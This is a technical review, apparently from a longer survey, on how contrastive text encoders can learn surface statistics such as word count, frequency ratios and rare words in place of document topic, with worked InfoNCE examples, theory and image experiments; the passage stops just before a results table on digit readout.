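# Shortcut features in contrastive learning on documents: when word counts, frequency ratios and rare words displace meaning

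## Instance discrimination and the surface statistics of documents

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data by comparing examples. The network receives an input and several candidates, one of which is another version of that input, and training adjusts its parameters until it can pick out that candidate. Engineers use the method to build models that turn images, sentences or whole documents into vectors for search, clustering and classification. When they train a model on documents, they hope it will have to represent what the documents are about to tell them apart.

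That hope can fail, because two versions of a document share more than their subject. They usually have similar lengths and similar proportions of frequent to infrequent words, and a rare word in one probably appears in the other. These properties are surface statistics, which a few lines of code can compute with no understanding of the text. If a surface statistic is enough to find the right candidate, a model may learn to represent that statistic well and the subject poorly. Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Topic Modeling as Multi-Objective Contrastive Optimization*, argued that this happens in neural topic models, networks that compress a document's word counts into a mixture of topics and reconstruct the counts from it.

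### The training task

An encoder is a network that maps an input to a vector, called the input's embedding. A text embedding has a fixed size whatever the length of the text (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*), so an encoder has to leave out most of the detail in a long document. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

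Replacing two words in the document "The striker scored twice and the keeper saved a penalty" with synonyms gives "The forward scored twice and the keeper stopped a penalty". Altering a document in this way is called augmentation, and each version is a view of the document. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, lists text augmentations that include synonym replacement, translation into another language and back, and swapping, inserting or deleting characters or words. If the striker sentence is the anchor, meaning the input to match, then the forward sentence is its positive, and a different document, such as "The central bank raised interest rates", is a negative. Training raises the anchor's similarity to the positive and lowers its similarity to the negative.

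An encoder that placed sport and finance in different directions would solve this small task. So would an encoder that registered only the number of words, which is ten for the anchor, ten for the positive and six for the negative. If we added the negative "The referee abandoned the match", topic would no longer be enough to identify the positive, but word count would be. If we instead added a ten-word sentence about banking, only topic would work. The usefulness of a feature therefore depends on the negatives. It also depends on the augmentation, since replacing single words with synonyms preserves the word count, whereas deleting half of them at random would make the count unreliable. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) discuss competing features in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using the example of a photograph's colours and the object in it, both of which survive when the two views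 are random crops of one picture.

The task is generally called instance discrimination. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) treated every image as its own class, which gave ImageNet 1.2 million classes instead of the usual 1,000. They expected this to be useful because of how ordinary classifiers behave. A network trained on labelled images rates a leopard as more like a jaguar than a bookcase, even though the labels don't contain this information, so the similarity must come from the images themselves.

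In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) pointed out a weakness in instance discrimination: the objective pushes all different inputs apart and contains no information about how they relate. Swapping two inputs, along with their views, in the embedding space leaves the loss unchanged, even if the swap separates similar inputs. Any grouping by meaning therefore has to come from the augmentation and the architecture.

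Many current text models keep the contrastive loss but define positives more loosely. Zhang and colleagues list titles paired with the bodies of web pages, posts with comments, and questions with answers. An answer is rarely the same length as its question, so length should be a much weaker clue for these pairs than for two altered copies of one document. A rare word, such as a product name, may still appear in both the question and the answer.

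### InfoNCE and temperature

The standard loss for the task is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced as the cross-entropy of identifying the positive among the candidates. For one anchor, in the form now common, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s(x,x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

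Here $x$ is the anchor, $x^+$ is the positive and $x_i^-$ is the $i$-th of $m$ negatives. The score $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, normally their cosine, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every score. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), and training minimises its average over many anchors. Whiteley notes that the original loss had no temperature. Wu and colleagues included one in their loss.

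Suppose the striker sentence has a similarity of 0.8 with its positive, 0.6 with the referee sentence and 0.1 with the bank sentence, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22, which sum to 9.49. The positive's probability is therefore 4.95/9.49, or 0.52, and the loss is $-\log 0.52$, about 0.65 nats. A model that scored all three candidates equally would give the positive a probability of one third and have a loss of 1.10 nats. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give the positive a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13 nats.

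Temperature also affects how much each negative matters. Wang and Liu showed that the gradient on each negative's similarity is proportional to its exponentiated score, so the most similar negatives receive the strongest push. In the example, the referee sentence receives 73% of the total push at a temperature of 0.5 and 99% at 0.1. It is a hard negative, meaning that it closely resembles the anchor, and it is the one that shares the anchor's subject. A low temperature can therefore push apart texts that a topic search should keep together.

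Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07 for images. Two later text models used lower values, 0.02 in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) and 0.01 in *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific and technological documents. Wang and Liu had warned that at extremely small temperatures only the nearest one or two negatives affect the loss, and the results get much worse. But they experimented on images, with altered copies as positives, whereas SciTBERT starts from a pretrained language model and learns from pairs of documents, so it isn't clear that the warning applies to it.

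### What the model receives

The older way of presenting a document to a model is the bag-of-words vector, which records how many times each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs and ignores word order. Neural topic models of the kind Nguyen and colleagues examined take these vectors as input. The table shows two invented documents, a match report and a note on loans, over a vocabulary of eight words. Both happen to mention marzipan.

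| Document | goal | match | keeper | penalty | bank | rate | bond | marzipan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Note on loans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The match report has five non-zero entries. Its largest count is 6 and its smallest non-zero count is 1, so the ratio between them is 6. The ratio excludes zeros because they would make it undefined for nearly every document. The last entry shows that the report contains a rare word. The note on loans has the same three features, although the cosine similarity of the two raw vectors is only 0.09.

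Nguyen and colleagues name these same statistics: the number of words with non-zero frequency, the ratio of maximum to minimum frequency, and the presence of what they call peculiar words. The first is close to document length, but appending a second copy of a text doubles its word count without changing the number of non-zero entries or the ratio. Neither of these two statistics depends on which words a document uses, so randomly reassigning the counts to other words would preserve both but lose the subject. A rare word, by contrast, can indicate the subject, though it doesn't always. The name of a drug may be the best single guide to what a medical paper is about, whereas the word "marzipan" in a match report is incidental.

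Rare words gain further weight from tf-idf, a common adjustment of the raw counts. The count of a word in the document (term frequency) is multiplied by its inverse document frequency, for which the textbook formula on the pages of Stanford NLP is

$$\mathrm{idf}_t = \log \frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $\mathrm{df}_t$ the number that contain the word $t$. In a collection of 10,000 documents, with logarithms to base 10, a word found in 1,000 documents has an idf of 1 and a word found in ten has an idf of 3. If marzipan is in ten documents and each of the other seven words in 1,000, the entry for marzipan rises from 1 to 3 and the rest stay put. The cosine similarity of the match report and the note on loans then goes from 0.09 to 0.21, and the whole increase comes from one incidental word.

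Most current encoders instead process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, and a transformer, the network type behind today's language models, mixes information between the tokens. This mixing alone ignores order, so the model also receives position information, for instance a vector for "first place" or "second place" added to the token's own. Finally, a pooling step combines the token vectors into one. *SciTBERT*, for example, averages them over a paper's title and abstract and scales the result to unit length.

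Nothing in this design removes the surface statistics. Positions give a direct clue to length, and a rare word appears as a distinctive token or run of tokens. The frequency ratio is harder to compute, since the network would have to count repetitions across the text. Even plain averaging preserves some information about length, which surprised Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to sort the averages into eight bands of sentence length. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common band. This is largely because an average of many roughly centred vectors tends to have a smaller norm than an average of few. Scaling the averages to unit norm would remove that trace of length, but not others.

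### Shortcuts, suppression and linear readout

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear elsewhere. Contrastive training has no labels to define success, so the term is used slightly differently here, to mean a feature that lowers the training loss but does not serve the representation's intended purpose.

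A shortcut can cause feature suppression, in which a model fails to represent one useful feature because another already solves the training task. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition. Let $\mu(\cdot \mid z)$ be the distribution of embeddings over all inputs for which the feature has the value $z$. The encoder suppresses the feature if $\mu(\cdot \mid z) = \mu(\cdot \mid z')$ for every pair of values, and distinguishes it if the distributions for any two different values do not overlap. If an encoder suppressed a document's subject, the embeddings of football reports and banking notes would have the same distribution. The formal definition covers only the outcome, so an encoder could also meet it because it is too small or was trained too briefly, without any shortcut being involved.

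Real encoders mostly fall between those extremes, so experimenters need a graded measure, usually linear readout. They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled inputs, train a classifier that can only take weighted sums of the coordinates, and report its accuracy on unseen inputs. This accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier identified 41 speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy from the trained network's embeddings and 27.6% from those of an untrained network of the same design. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy on the trained network's embeddings to 72.5%. Those embeddings evidently contained some information that a weighted sum could not extract, so a poor linear readout does not prove complete suppression.

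Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a classifier that accurately predicts a property from embeddings shows a correlation between the two, and that the model may not use the property. He cites experiments in which a classifier recovered a linguistic property from a model, although the property was the same in all of the model's training examples and so could not have helped with its task.

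Testing single coordinates is cruder and gives mixed results for length. *SPARTA* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.96 between the number of tokens and one of the 768 coordinates of SONAR, an encoder whose vectors a decoder can turn back into text. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examines another embedding and finds no coordinate strongly correlated with length. The second result may reflect the different encoder. Length could also be spread thinly over many coordinates, in which case a linear readout would detect it.

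Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the embedding is for. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". SONAR's length coordinate helps to reconstruct a text but may interfere with matching a sentence to its longer paraphrase. Length is noise for someone searching by topic or asking whether online comments have grown more alike. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), the same 20,000 comments were cut at different lengths, and their average similarity under one sentence encoder rose with length from 0.45 to 0.61. But a length feature would help a librarian sort sonnets from novels, and frequency ratios and rare words might be more useful than subject matter to a scholar trying to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet.

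Different kinds of evidence can establish different things. A proof about the loss function shows which encoders could minimise it, but not which one training will produce. Planting a feature of known strength in the data can show that it keeps an encoder from learning another feature, although Chen and colleagues concede that many of their constructed images are not fully realistic. Worked examples from a topic model can show that a failure occurs, but give little evidence of how often. Comparing training runs on ordinary text is closer to practice, provided that the runs differ in little besides the factor being tested. Measurements on a trained model show what its embeddings contain or respond to, but seldom which part of training was responsible. A remedy that improves scores supports the shortcut explanation only if reliance on the shortcut also falls.

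## Theory: when surface statistics are enough to minimise the loss

Suppose a training batch gives each anchor 64 candidates, one positive and 63 negatives. A model that scores them equally has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Now suppose documents have 32 equally common word counts, and an encoder captures a document's exact word count and nothing else. It cannot distinguish the positive from negatives of the same length. If $N$ negatives have that length, the positive's probability is $1/(1+N)$ and the loss is $\ln(1+N)$. The average of $N$ is 63/32, and since the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, the expected loss is at most $\ln(1+63/32)$, or 1.09 nats.

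The same reasoning applies to an encoder that registers only a topic label with 20 equally common values, and to one that registers both features and so sorts documents into 640 combinations. The last column of the table gives the exact averages, which follow from the binomial distribution of $N$.

| What the encoder registers | Loss at most (nats) | Exact average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.16 | 4.16 |
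| Topic only | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Word count only | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Topic and word count | 0.09 | 0.07 |

An encoder that ignores topic therefore reaches a lower loss here than one that assigns every document to its correct topic. That ranking depends on the invented numbers, and 10 word counts with 200 topics would reverse it. More generally, whichever feature the encoder learns first weakens the incentive to learn the other. Learning the topic from scratch lowers the loss by about 2.8 nats, but learning it after word count lowers the loss by only 0.9, about a third as much.

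A larger batch restores most of the incentive to learn the topic. With 64,000 candidates, many negatives have the same word count as the anchor, so learning the topic lowers the loss by almost ln 20, or 3.0 nats, whether or not the encoder already represents word count.

The example rests on three assumptions. The first is a temperature so low that negatives with a different word count add almost nothing to the loss. If the positive's embedding coincides with the anchor's and all 63 negatives are at right angles to it, the loss is practically zero at a temperature of 0.05 but 2.25 nats at 0.5, and no encoder can average less than that at 0.5. The second is that word count and topic are independent. If match reports were short and legal judgments long, word count would reveal part of the topic. The third is that the two views have exactly the same word count, which rules out random deletion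 of words.

Word counts in real collections are also skewed. If half of the documents had one common length and the rest were spread evenly over the other 31 lengths, the bound for the word-count encoder would rise from 1.09 to 2.09 nats. Length would almost identify an unusually long document but barely narrow down a typical one, so topic would help more with typical documents.

### What the best possible score rewards

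We can also ask how an ideal model would score a pair of texts if nothing limited its encoder. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that augmentation produces $y$ as the positive for the anchor $x$, and $p(y)$ the probability of drawing $y$ as a negative. Exactly one of the candidates $y_1, \dots, y_K$ is the positive, and each is equally likely to be it before the model looks at them. By Bayes' rule,

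$$P(y_i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}.$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. InfoNCE computes its probabilities by exponentiating $s/\tau$ and dividing by the sum, so the optimal score is

$$\frac{s(x,y)}{\tau} = \ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is any quantity that depends only on the anchor and cancels out of the fraction. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $x$ and $y$. It is large when two texts occur together as views of one document far more often than they would by coincidence.

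To see what this means for words, suppose that each word $w$ occurs in a fraction $q_w$ of documents, independently of every other word, and that both views keep every word. The probability of the pair is then just the probability of the document, and the pointwise mutual information is

$$\sum_{w \text{ present}} -\ln q_w \; + \sum_{w \text{ absent}} -\ln(1-q_w).$$

Under these assumptions, a shared word found in one document in 10,000 adds 9.2 nats, and a shared word found in one in 20 adds 3.0. The shared absence of a word adds very little. The quantity $-\ln q_w$ is the inverse document frequency from tf-idf, with natural logarithms. Tf-idf therefore applies a weighting to the input that the ideal contrastive score would apply anyway.

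If the views keep every word, the task doesn't need these weights, because only the positive matches the anchor completely and any score that requires a complete match will find it. The weights matter once augmentation deletes words. Suppose that each view keeps each word with probability 0.7. Both views then keep a given word only 49% of the time, but when they do, it still adds exactly $-\ln q_w$ to the score, because deletion lowers the chance of finding the word in both views of one document and the chance of a coincidental match by the same factor. A rare word that appears in only one view lowers the score by about 1.2 nats.

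One such word is nearly enough for a batch of 64. If a word occurs in one document in 10,000, the chance that none of the 63 negatives contains it is 99.4%. Any particular rare word is absent from most documents, but if a vocabulary had 20,000 words of that frequency, the average document would contain two of them and 86% of documents would contain at least one.

Words in real documents are not independent, and this affects which ones matter. When the views keep every word, the ideal score can be summed one word at a time, with each word contributing $-\ln$ of its probability given the words already counted. After "goal", "striker" and "referee", the word "penalty" is unsurprising and adds little, while "marzipan" in the same document adds almost its full weight. The ideal score therefore gives extra weight to rare words unrelated to the rest of the document, the words a topic model should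 ignore.

A real encoder may be unable to express such a score. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so $s/\tau$ has a range of 40 nats at a temperature of 0.05 but only 4 nats at 0.5, which is too narrow for even one difference of 9.2 nats. The derivation describes the score that the loss pushes an encoder towards, but experiments are needed to measure how close trained encoders come to it.

### Optimal encoders that ignore the subject

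The example with 64,000 candidates might suggest that enough negatives would force an encoder to learn everything useful. Robinson and colleagues proved otherwise for an idealised model. In their model, an input has several independent features, and each feature is a point drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension as the sphere on which the embeddings lie. The encoder can be any function, however complicated. As the number of negatives grows without limit, InfoNCE (less a constant and the logarithm of the number of negatives) becomes the sum of two terms:

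$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The left-hand term is zero when the views of an input have the same embedding. The right-hand term is lowest when embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere.

If an encoder copies one feature into the embedding and discards the rest, two views of an input get the same embedding because they share that feature. The feature is spread evenly over its sphere, so the embeddings are too. Both terms of the loss are therefore at their minimum, whichever feature the encoder copies. This proves Proposition 1, that for any feature, one optimal encoder suppresses it and another distinguishes it. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the loss inherently allows features to be suppressed. In their experiments with images, a lower loss sometimes went with poorer readout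 of particular features.

Proposition 2 covers batches in which the positive and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, so that the feature can't help to identify the positive. For each value of the feature, an optimal encoder spreads the embeddings evenly over the whole sphere. Their distribution is then the same for every value, which means the encoder suppresses the feature. If every batch contained documents of a single length, an optimal encoder's embeddings would contain no information about length, and the same would be true of subject if every batch contained documents on a single subject. Choosing hard negatives can therefore suppress either length or subject, depending on which of them the negatives share with the anchor.

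The assumptions fit some surface statistics better than others. Word count is a single whole number with a skewed distribution, and many documents share the same value. No encoder can spread a few hundred values evenly over a continuous sphere, so an encoder of word count alone would not be optimal in this limit and could lower its loss by also encoding the topic. The ratio of maximum to minimum frequency has the same problem. The set of rare words in a document fits much better, because it has many dimensions and is close to unique. Proposition 1 therefore applies more directly to rare words than to the other two statistics, which come close to solving the task only when batches are limited, as in the example of 64. The assumption that features are independent is unrealistic for all three.

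A more recent theorem suggests that the loss can favour features that the views share. In the model of Robinson and colleagues, the positive differs from the anchor only in ways that an encoder can undo. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) instead lets some underlying features vary between anchor and positive. If the positive can fall anywhere in the feature space, with nearby points more likely, every optimal encoder preserves the distances between inputs. The paper calls this coverage requirement the diversity condition. It fails when the positive always shares some feature exactly with the anchor, as it would share word count under synonym replacement. An encoder that shrinks the varying features, and so exaggerates the fixed one, then has a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves distances.

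They tested this by applying one of five transformations to points on an ordinary sphere and feeding the results to a small network. They measured $R^2$, the share of variation in the true coordinates that a linear function of the embeddings could explain. When all coordinates varied between views, $R^2$ was at least 0.99. When one coordinate stayed fixed, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the transformations and to 0.72 for the fifth, where results varied widely between runs.

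Synonym replacement preserves both word count and subject, so both belong to the fixed part that the encoder exaggerates. The theorem doesn't rank features within that part, so it doesn't prove that word count displaces subject. It better explains why an encoder might exaggerate both at the expense of finer differences in wording.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also considered negatives that match the anchor on the fixed features, and reached a milder conclusion than Proposition 2. Optimal encoders in their model may keep those features, because the positives scatter around the anchor and the encoder only has to reproduce that scatter. In the simulations, such negatives brought $R^2$ back to 0.60–0.65. Matching negatives by length should therefore remove the reward for encoding length, but it may not remove length from the embeddings.

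### A model in which the parts share only a topic

*Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) also proves a favourable theorem about documents. It assumes that a topic model generates the collection. The model draws a mixture of topics for each document. For each word, it then draws a topic from that mixture and a word from that topic's vocabulary. The contrastive task is to judge whether two half-documents come from the same document. The ideal solution again depends on the ratio of the halves' joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities.

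In the simplest case each document has a single topic $k$. Once we know the topic, the two halves $x$ and $x'$ are independent, because the model draws every word separately. Applying Bayes' rule to the result of Tosh and colleagues gives

$$\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)\,P(x')} = \sum_k \frac{P(k \mid x)\,P(k \mid x')}{P(k)}.$$

The words affect the right-hand side only through what they reveal about the topic. Suppose that sport and finance are the only topics and are equally common, and that one half is 90% likely to be about sport and the other 80%. The ratio is then $(0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.5$, or 1.48. With 20 equally common topics, the ratio can't exceed 20, so its logarithm can't exceed 3.0 nats. Finding "marzipan" in both halves can't add 9.2 nats here, because the word matters only as evidence about the topic.

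Tosh and colleagues represent a document by its ratios with a fixed set of landmark documents. Each ratio is a weighted sum of the document's topic probabilities, so with enough suitably varied landmarks, a linear function of the ratios recovers those probabilities exactly. For documents that mix topics, they also assume that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic (this is not the anchor of a contrastive task). Linear functions of the ratios can then give the expected value of any polynomial in the topic proportions. For 20 topics, 21 landmarks are enough for the proportions and 231 for products of two proportions.

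This works because only the topic makes the halves of a document more alike than chance. In real documents, the halves are also alike in other ways. Cutting each document in the middle gives halves of equal length. If there are 32 equally common lengths, independent of topic, a match in length multiplies the ratio by 32 and adds 3.5 nats, more than the topic can ever add. An author who writes "whilst" in one half will probably write it in the other. Names and technical terms also recur. Suppose a surname appears in 1 in 10,000 second halves overall, but in 50% of those whose first half contains it. Its recurrence multiplies the ratio by 5,000 and adds 8.5 nats, most of which reflects the document's identity rather than its topic.

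Even so, shared length would not erase the topic from this ideal representation. Tosh and colleagues point out that their single-topic argument assumes only that a document's halves are independent given the hidden variable. The hidden variable could therefore combine topic and length, and the ratios would reveal both. With 20 topics and 32 lengths, there would be 640 combinations, which in general would take at least 640 landmarks to separate. The topic can be lost only if something is limited, such as the embedding size, the number of negatives or the amount of training. The theorem describes an ideal score for pairs of documents, whereas an ordinary encoder must compress each document into one vector before any comparison.

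### Mutual information as a goal

Averaging the pointwise mutual information over positive pairs gives the mutual information of the two views, which is the amount of information, in nats, that one view gives about the other. In the opening example, two views that share only word count have a mutual information of ln 32, or 3.5 nats. If they also share topic, it is ln 640, or 6.5 nats. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information, equal to the logarithm of the number of candidates minus the loss. The encoder that uses both features has a loss of 0.07, so its bound is only 4.09 nats. With 64 candidates, the bound cannot exceed 4.16 nats for any encoder, so it leaves out most of the information that topic adds.

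Some researchers had explained contrastive learning as an attempt to maximise mutual information. This objective counts a nat of information about a document's length as much as a nat about its subject, which is a problem for anyone interested in topics. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) concluded in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that views should share as little information as possible while each keeps everything relevant to the eventual task. For 20-way topic classification, the ideal views would share only the 3.0 nats that identify the topic. With less shared information, the encoder would lose some of what the task requires, and with more it would also encode irrelevant detail. In an experiment with pairs of patches from the same photograph, accuracy rose and then fell as the distance between the patches increased.

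The proof assumes that encoders keep all the information the views share. If so, a shared word count would be encoded alongside the topic as noise and couldn't displace it. But Tian and colleagues found displacement when they trained encoders on moving digits over photographic backgrounds. A linear classifier misread 16.8% of digits when the views shared only the digit, and 88.2% when they shared the background too, close to the 90% expected from guessing. They suggest that the background carried more information and served as a shortcut. Their principle is still a sensible guide to choosing views, but it can't explain suppression, because the proof's assumption rules it out.

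Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) made a more basic objection in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, which is that reversible changes to a representation leave mutual information unchanged. For example, lossless compression of a document preserves all the information about its subject, but a linear classifier would struggle to find the subject in the compressed bits.

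They demonstrated this with the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits, using encoders that were reversible by construction, so that every setting of the encoder has the maximum mutual information. Training with InfoNCE still made the digits easier for a linear classifier to identify than from the raw pixels, where it was right about 85% of the time. Training the same type of encoder to thwart a linear classifier made the digits much harder to identify. They also trained a plain network and a convolutional network, which processes an image in small neighbourhoods, to the same value of the bound. The digits were clearly easier to identify from the convolutional network's output. Both kinds of network had reached about 94% when trained with labels, so the plain network was capable of the task.

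Tschannen and colleagues also showed that InfoNCE is no longer a lower bound on mutual information if the negatives are not independent of one another. This would apply to batches of documents that have similar lengths or come from the same source. We therefore can't conclude that one encoder has captured more information than another by comparing their losses on differently constructed batches.

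The difference between having information and making it accessible also matters for what we call suppression. Under the definition by Robinson and colleagues, an encoder suppresses a feature only if the embeddings show no trace of it, so a reversible encoder suppresses nothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, which proposes a different training objective, define suppression by linear readout. They first choose target features $h_1, \dots, h_q$ without reference to the encoder, and measure the error of the best linear prediction of each:

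$$e_j(f) = \inf_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_j(X) - a^\top\left(f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

The encoder $f$ suppresses features relative to this list if any error is above zero. Hardly any real encoder would pass such a strict test, but the size of the error is still useful. Choosing the list also makes the purpose of the embeddings explicit.

### Which solution training finds

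If good and bad encoders can have the same loss, whether training produces a good one must depend on the network's architecture and the training procedure. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that the loss alone guarantees very little when no two inputs can produce the same view. Given any encoder, they construct another with an equal or lower loss, but a linear classifier using its embeddings does scarcely better than chance on two equally common classes. They do this by reassigning embeddings among inputs, much like the swaps Wang and Liu described. The proof requires the embedding to have few dimensions relative to the number of possible inputs. If embeddings must have unit length, it also requires the random alterations to work the same way for every input.

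Real inputs seem to come close to meeting this condition. In the same paper, a network learned to identify which of 5,000 photographs of the same class an altered view came from, with more than 99.5% accuracy. Long documents probably come even closer, since few passages could be mistaken for part of another document after losing a third of their words.

A toy example from Saunshi and colleagues shows how an encoder's architecture can determine what it learns. Each input is a list of values that are either 1 or −1, and its label depends on the first few. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a single random number between 0 and 1. Although this changes only values that don't affect the label, it preserves their signs, so an encoder can still recover the whole input and use any part of it.

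| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to succeed | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to fail | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Small neural network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss but almost perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the bad solutions. Penalising large weights barely changed the neural network's loss but raised its accuracy by 15 points.

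Saunshi and colleagues found something similar in text. They trained three encoders from scratch on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. One averaged a learned vector for each word, one was a GRU (an older network that reads words in sequence) and one was a transformer. The averaging encoder reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation they tried, although its contrastive loss was somewhat worse than the others'. When the views were copies with 30% of the tokens deleted, the transformer achieved a very low loss but failed to separate the topics. Shuffling the remaining tokens improved its accuracy, but not to the level of the averaging encoder, which suggests that word order was part of the shortcut. When each view was the left or right half of the article, both the GRU and the transformer failed. Both succeeded when the full article was added as a third possible view,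 but the paper does not establish why.

These results suggest that word statistics don't always hurt an encoder. The most successful encoder used only word counts as input, including those of all the rare words, while the less successful ones could also use word order. We don't know which features the transformer relied on, because the experiment measured only topic accuracy. All three encoders also started from random weights, so the results may not carry over to current text models, which usually start from a pretrained language model.

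In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) built on the argument of Saunshi and colleagues by proving that an encoder with limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. With documents, such an encoder may therefore be protected from shortcuts it can't easily compute. A small transformer, for example, might exploit rare words more readily than frequency ratios, which are harder for it to compute.

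The preference for simple solutions can also favour other features over a document's subject. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed a linear encoder trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that squares the similarities of negatives instead of exponentiating them. They looked at the encoder with the smallest weights (the minimum norm) among those with the lowest possible loss. If the embedding has too few dimensions for every feature, this encoder keeps the features with the largest variance, meaning those that differ most between inputs. It can therefore lose the feature that matters, even though another encoder with the same loss keeps it.

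Suppose that the embedding has three dimensions, and that the variances are 0.9 for length, 0.8 for style and 0.6 for subject. The theorem assigns one dimension to a constant term with the value 1. Length and style take the other two, so the simplest optimal encoder gives subject a weight of exactly zero. With a fourth dimension, it would represent subject too. In the batch of 64, by contrast, learning the topic still had some value after word count. But the result here depends on the units used. Length has no natural scale on which to compare it with subject, and a deep network can rescale its inputs, so we couldn't predict suppression in a real collection by measuring variances.

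A larger embedding doesn't always help the encoder keep the relevant feature. Xue and colleagues proved this for inputs with so many possible irrelevant features that each training example almost certainly contains one that no other example has. If augmentation preserves these features but slightly disturbs the relevant one, the simplest optimal encoder drops the relevant feature whatever the size of the embedding. Rare words fit this description well. Synonym replacement changes ordinary words, including many that indicate the subject, but usually leaves surnames and product names alone because they have no synonyms.

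Xue and colleagues' theorems describe the simplest optimal encoder, the one with the smallest weights, but they did not prove that training by gradient descent generally produces it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and it often ends at simple solutions. In simulations with the linear encoder, it behaved as the theorem predicts. The weight on the relevant feature fell once an irrelevant feature had greater variance, and when the two variances were equal, different runs kept different features. Deep networks showed a similar pattern in experiments on images with planted random bits. Xue and colleagues noted in 2023 that theorists still disagreed about which kind of simplicity gradient descent leads to, even in the matrix problems to which this type of loss reduces.

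## Experiments with planted features

Theorems about the loss don't establish which feature a network will learn when any of several would suffice. Researchers can find out for a particular case by adding an easy feature to the training data, controlling how informative it is, and measuring how well the network still represents everything else. If two sets of training runs differ only in the planted feature, that feature must cause any consistent difference between the encoders. Most of this work is on images, where a researcher can draw a digit on a photograph without changing most of the picture.

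### Digits that compete with objects and with each other

Chen and colleagues built three datasets of this kind and trained models on them with SimCLR, a standard form of instance discrimination for images in which the views are random crops, often with distorted colours. For the first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, they gave each ImageNet photograph a handwritten digit from MNIST and copied it onto nine fixed places, so that most crops would include it. The two views therefore shared both the digit and the photographed object.

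The number of different digit images controlled how useful the digits were. A digit image shared by every photograph could not help to identify the positive, but with thousands of different images, the digit would be a very good clue. As the number rose, a linear classifier became better at identifying the digit from the embedding and much worse at identifying the object. Batch size made almost no difference. When the researchers trained a network on the same pictures with ImageNet labels, the number of digit images hardly affected its accuracy, so the digits had not simply hidden the objects.

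Each image in the second dataset, MultiDigits, has two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. After training, the researchers placed single digits on the canvas and measured linear readout for each size. The table gives the results for the small digit, in per cent.

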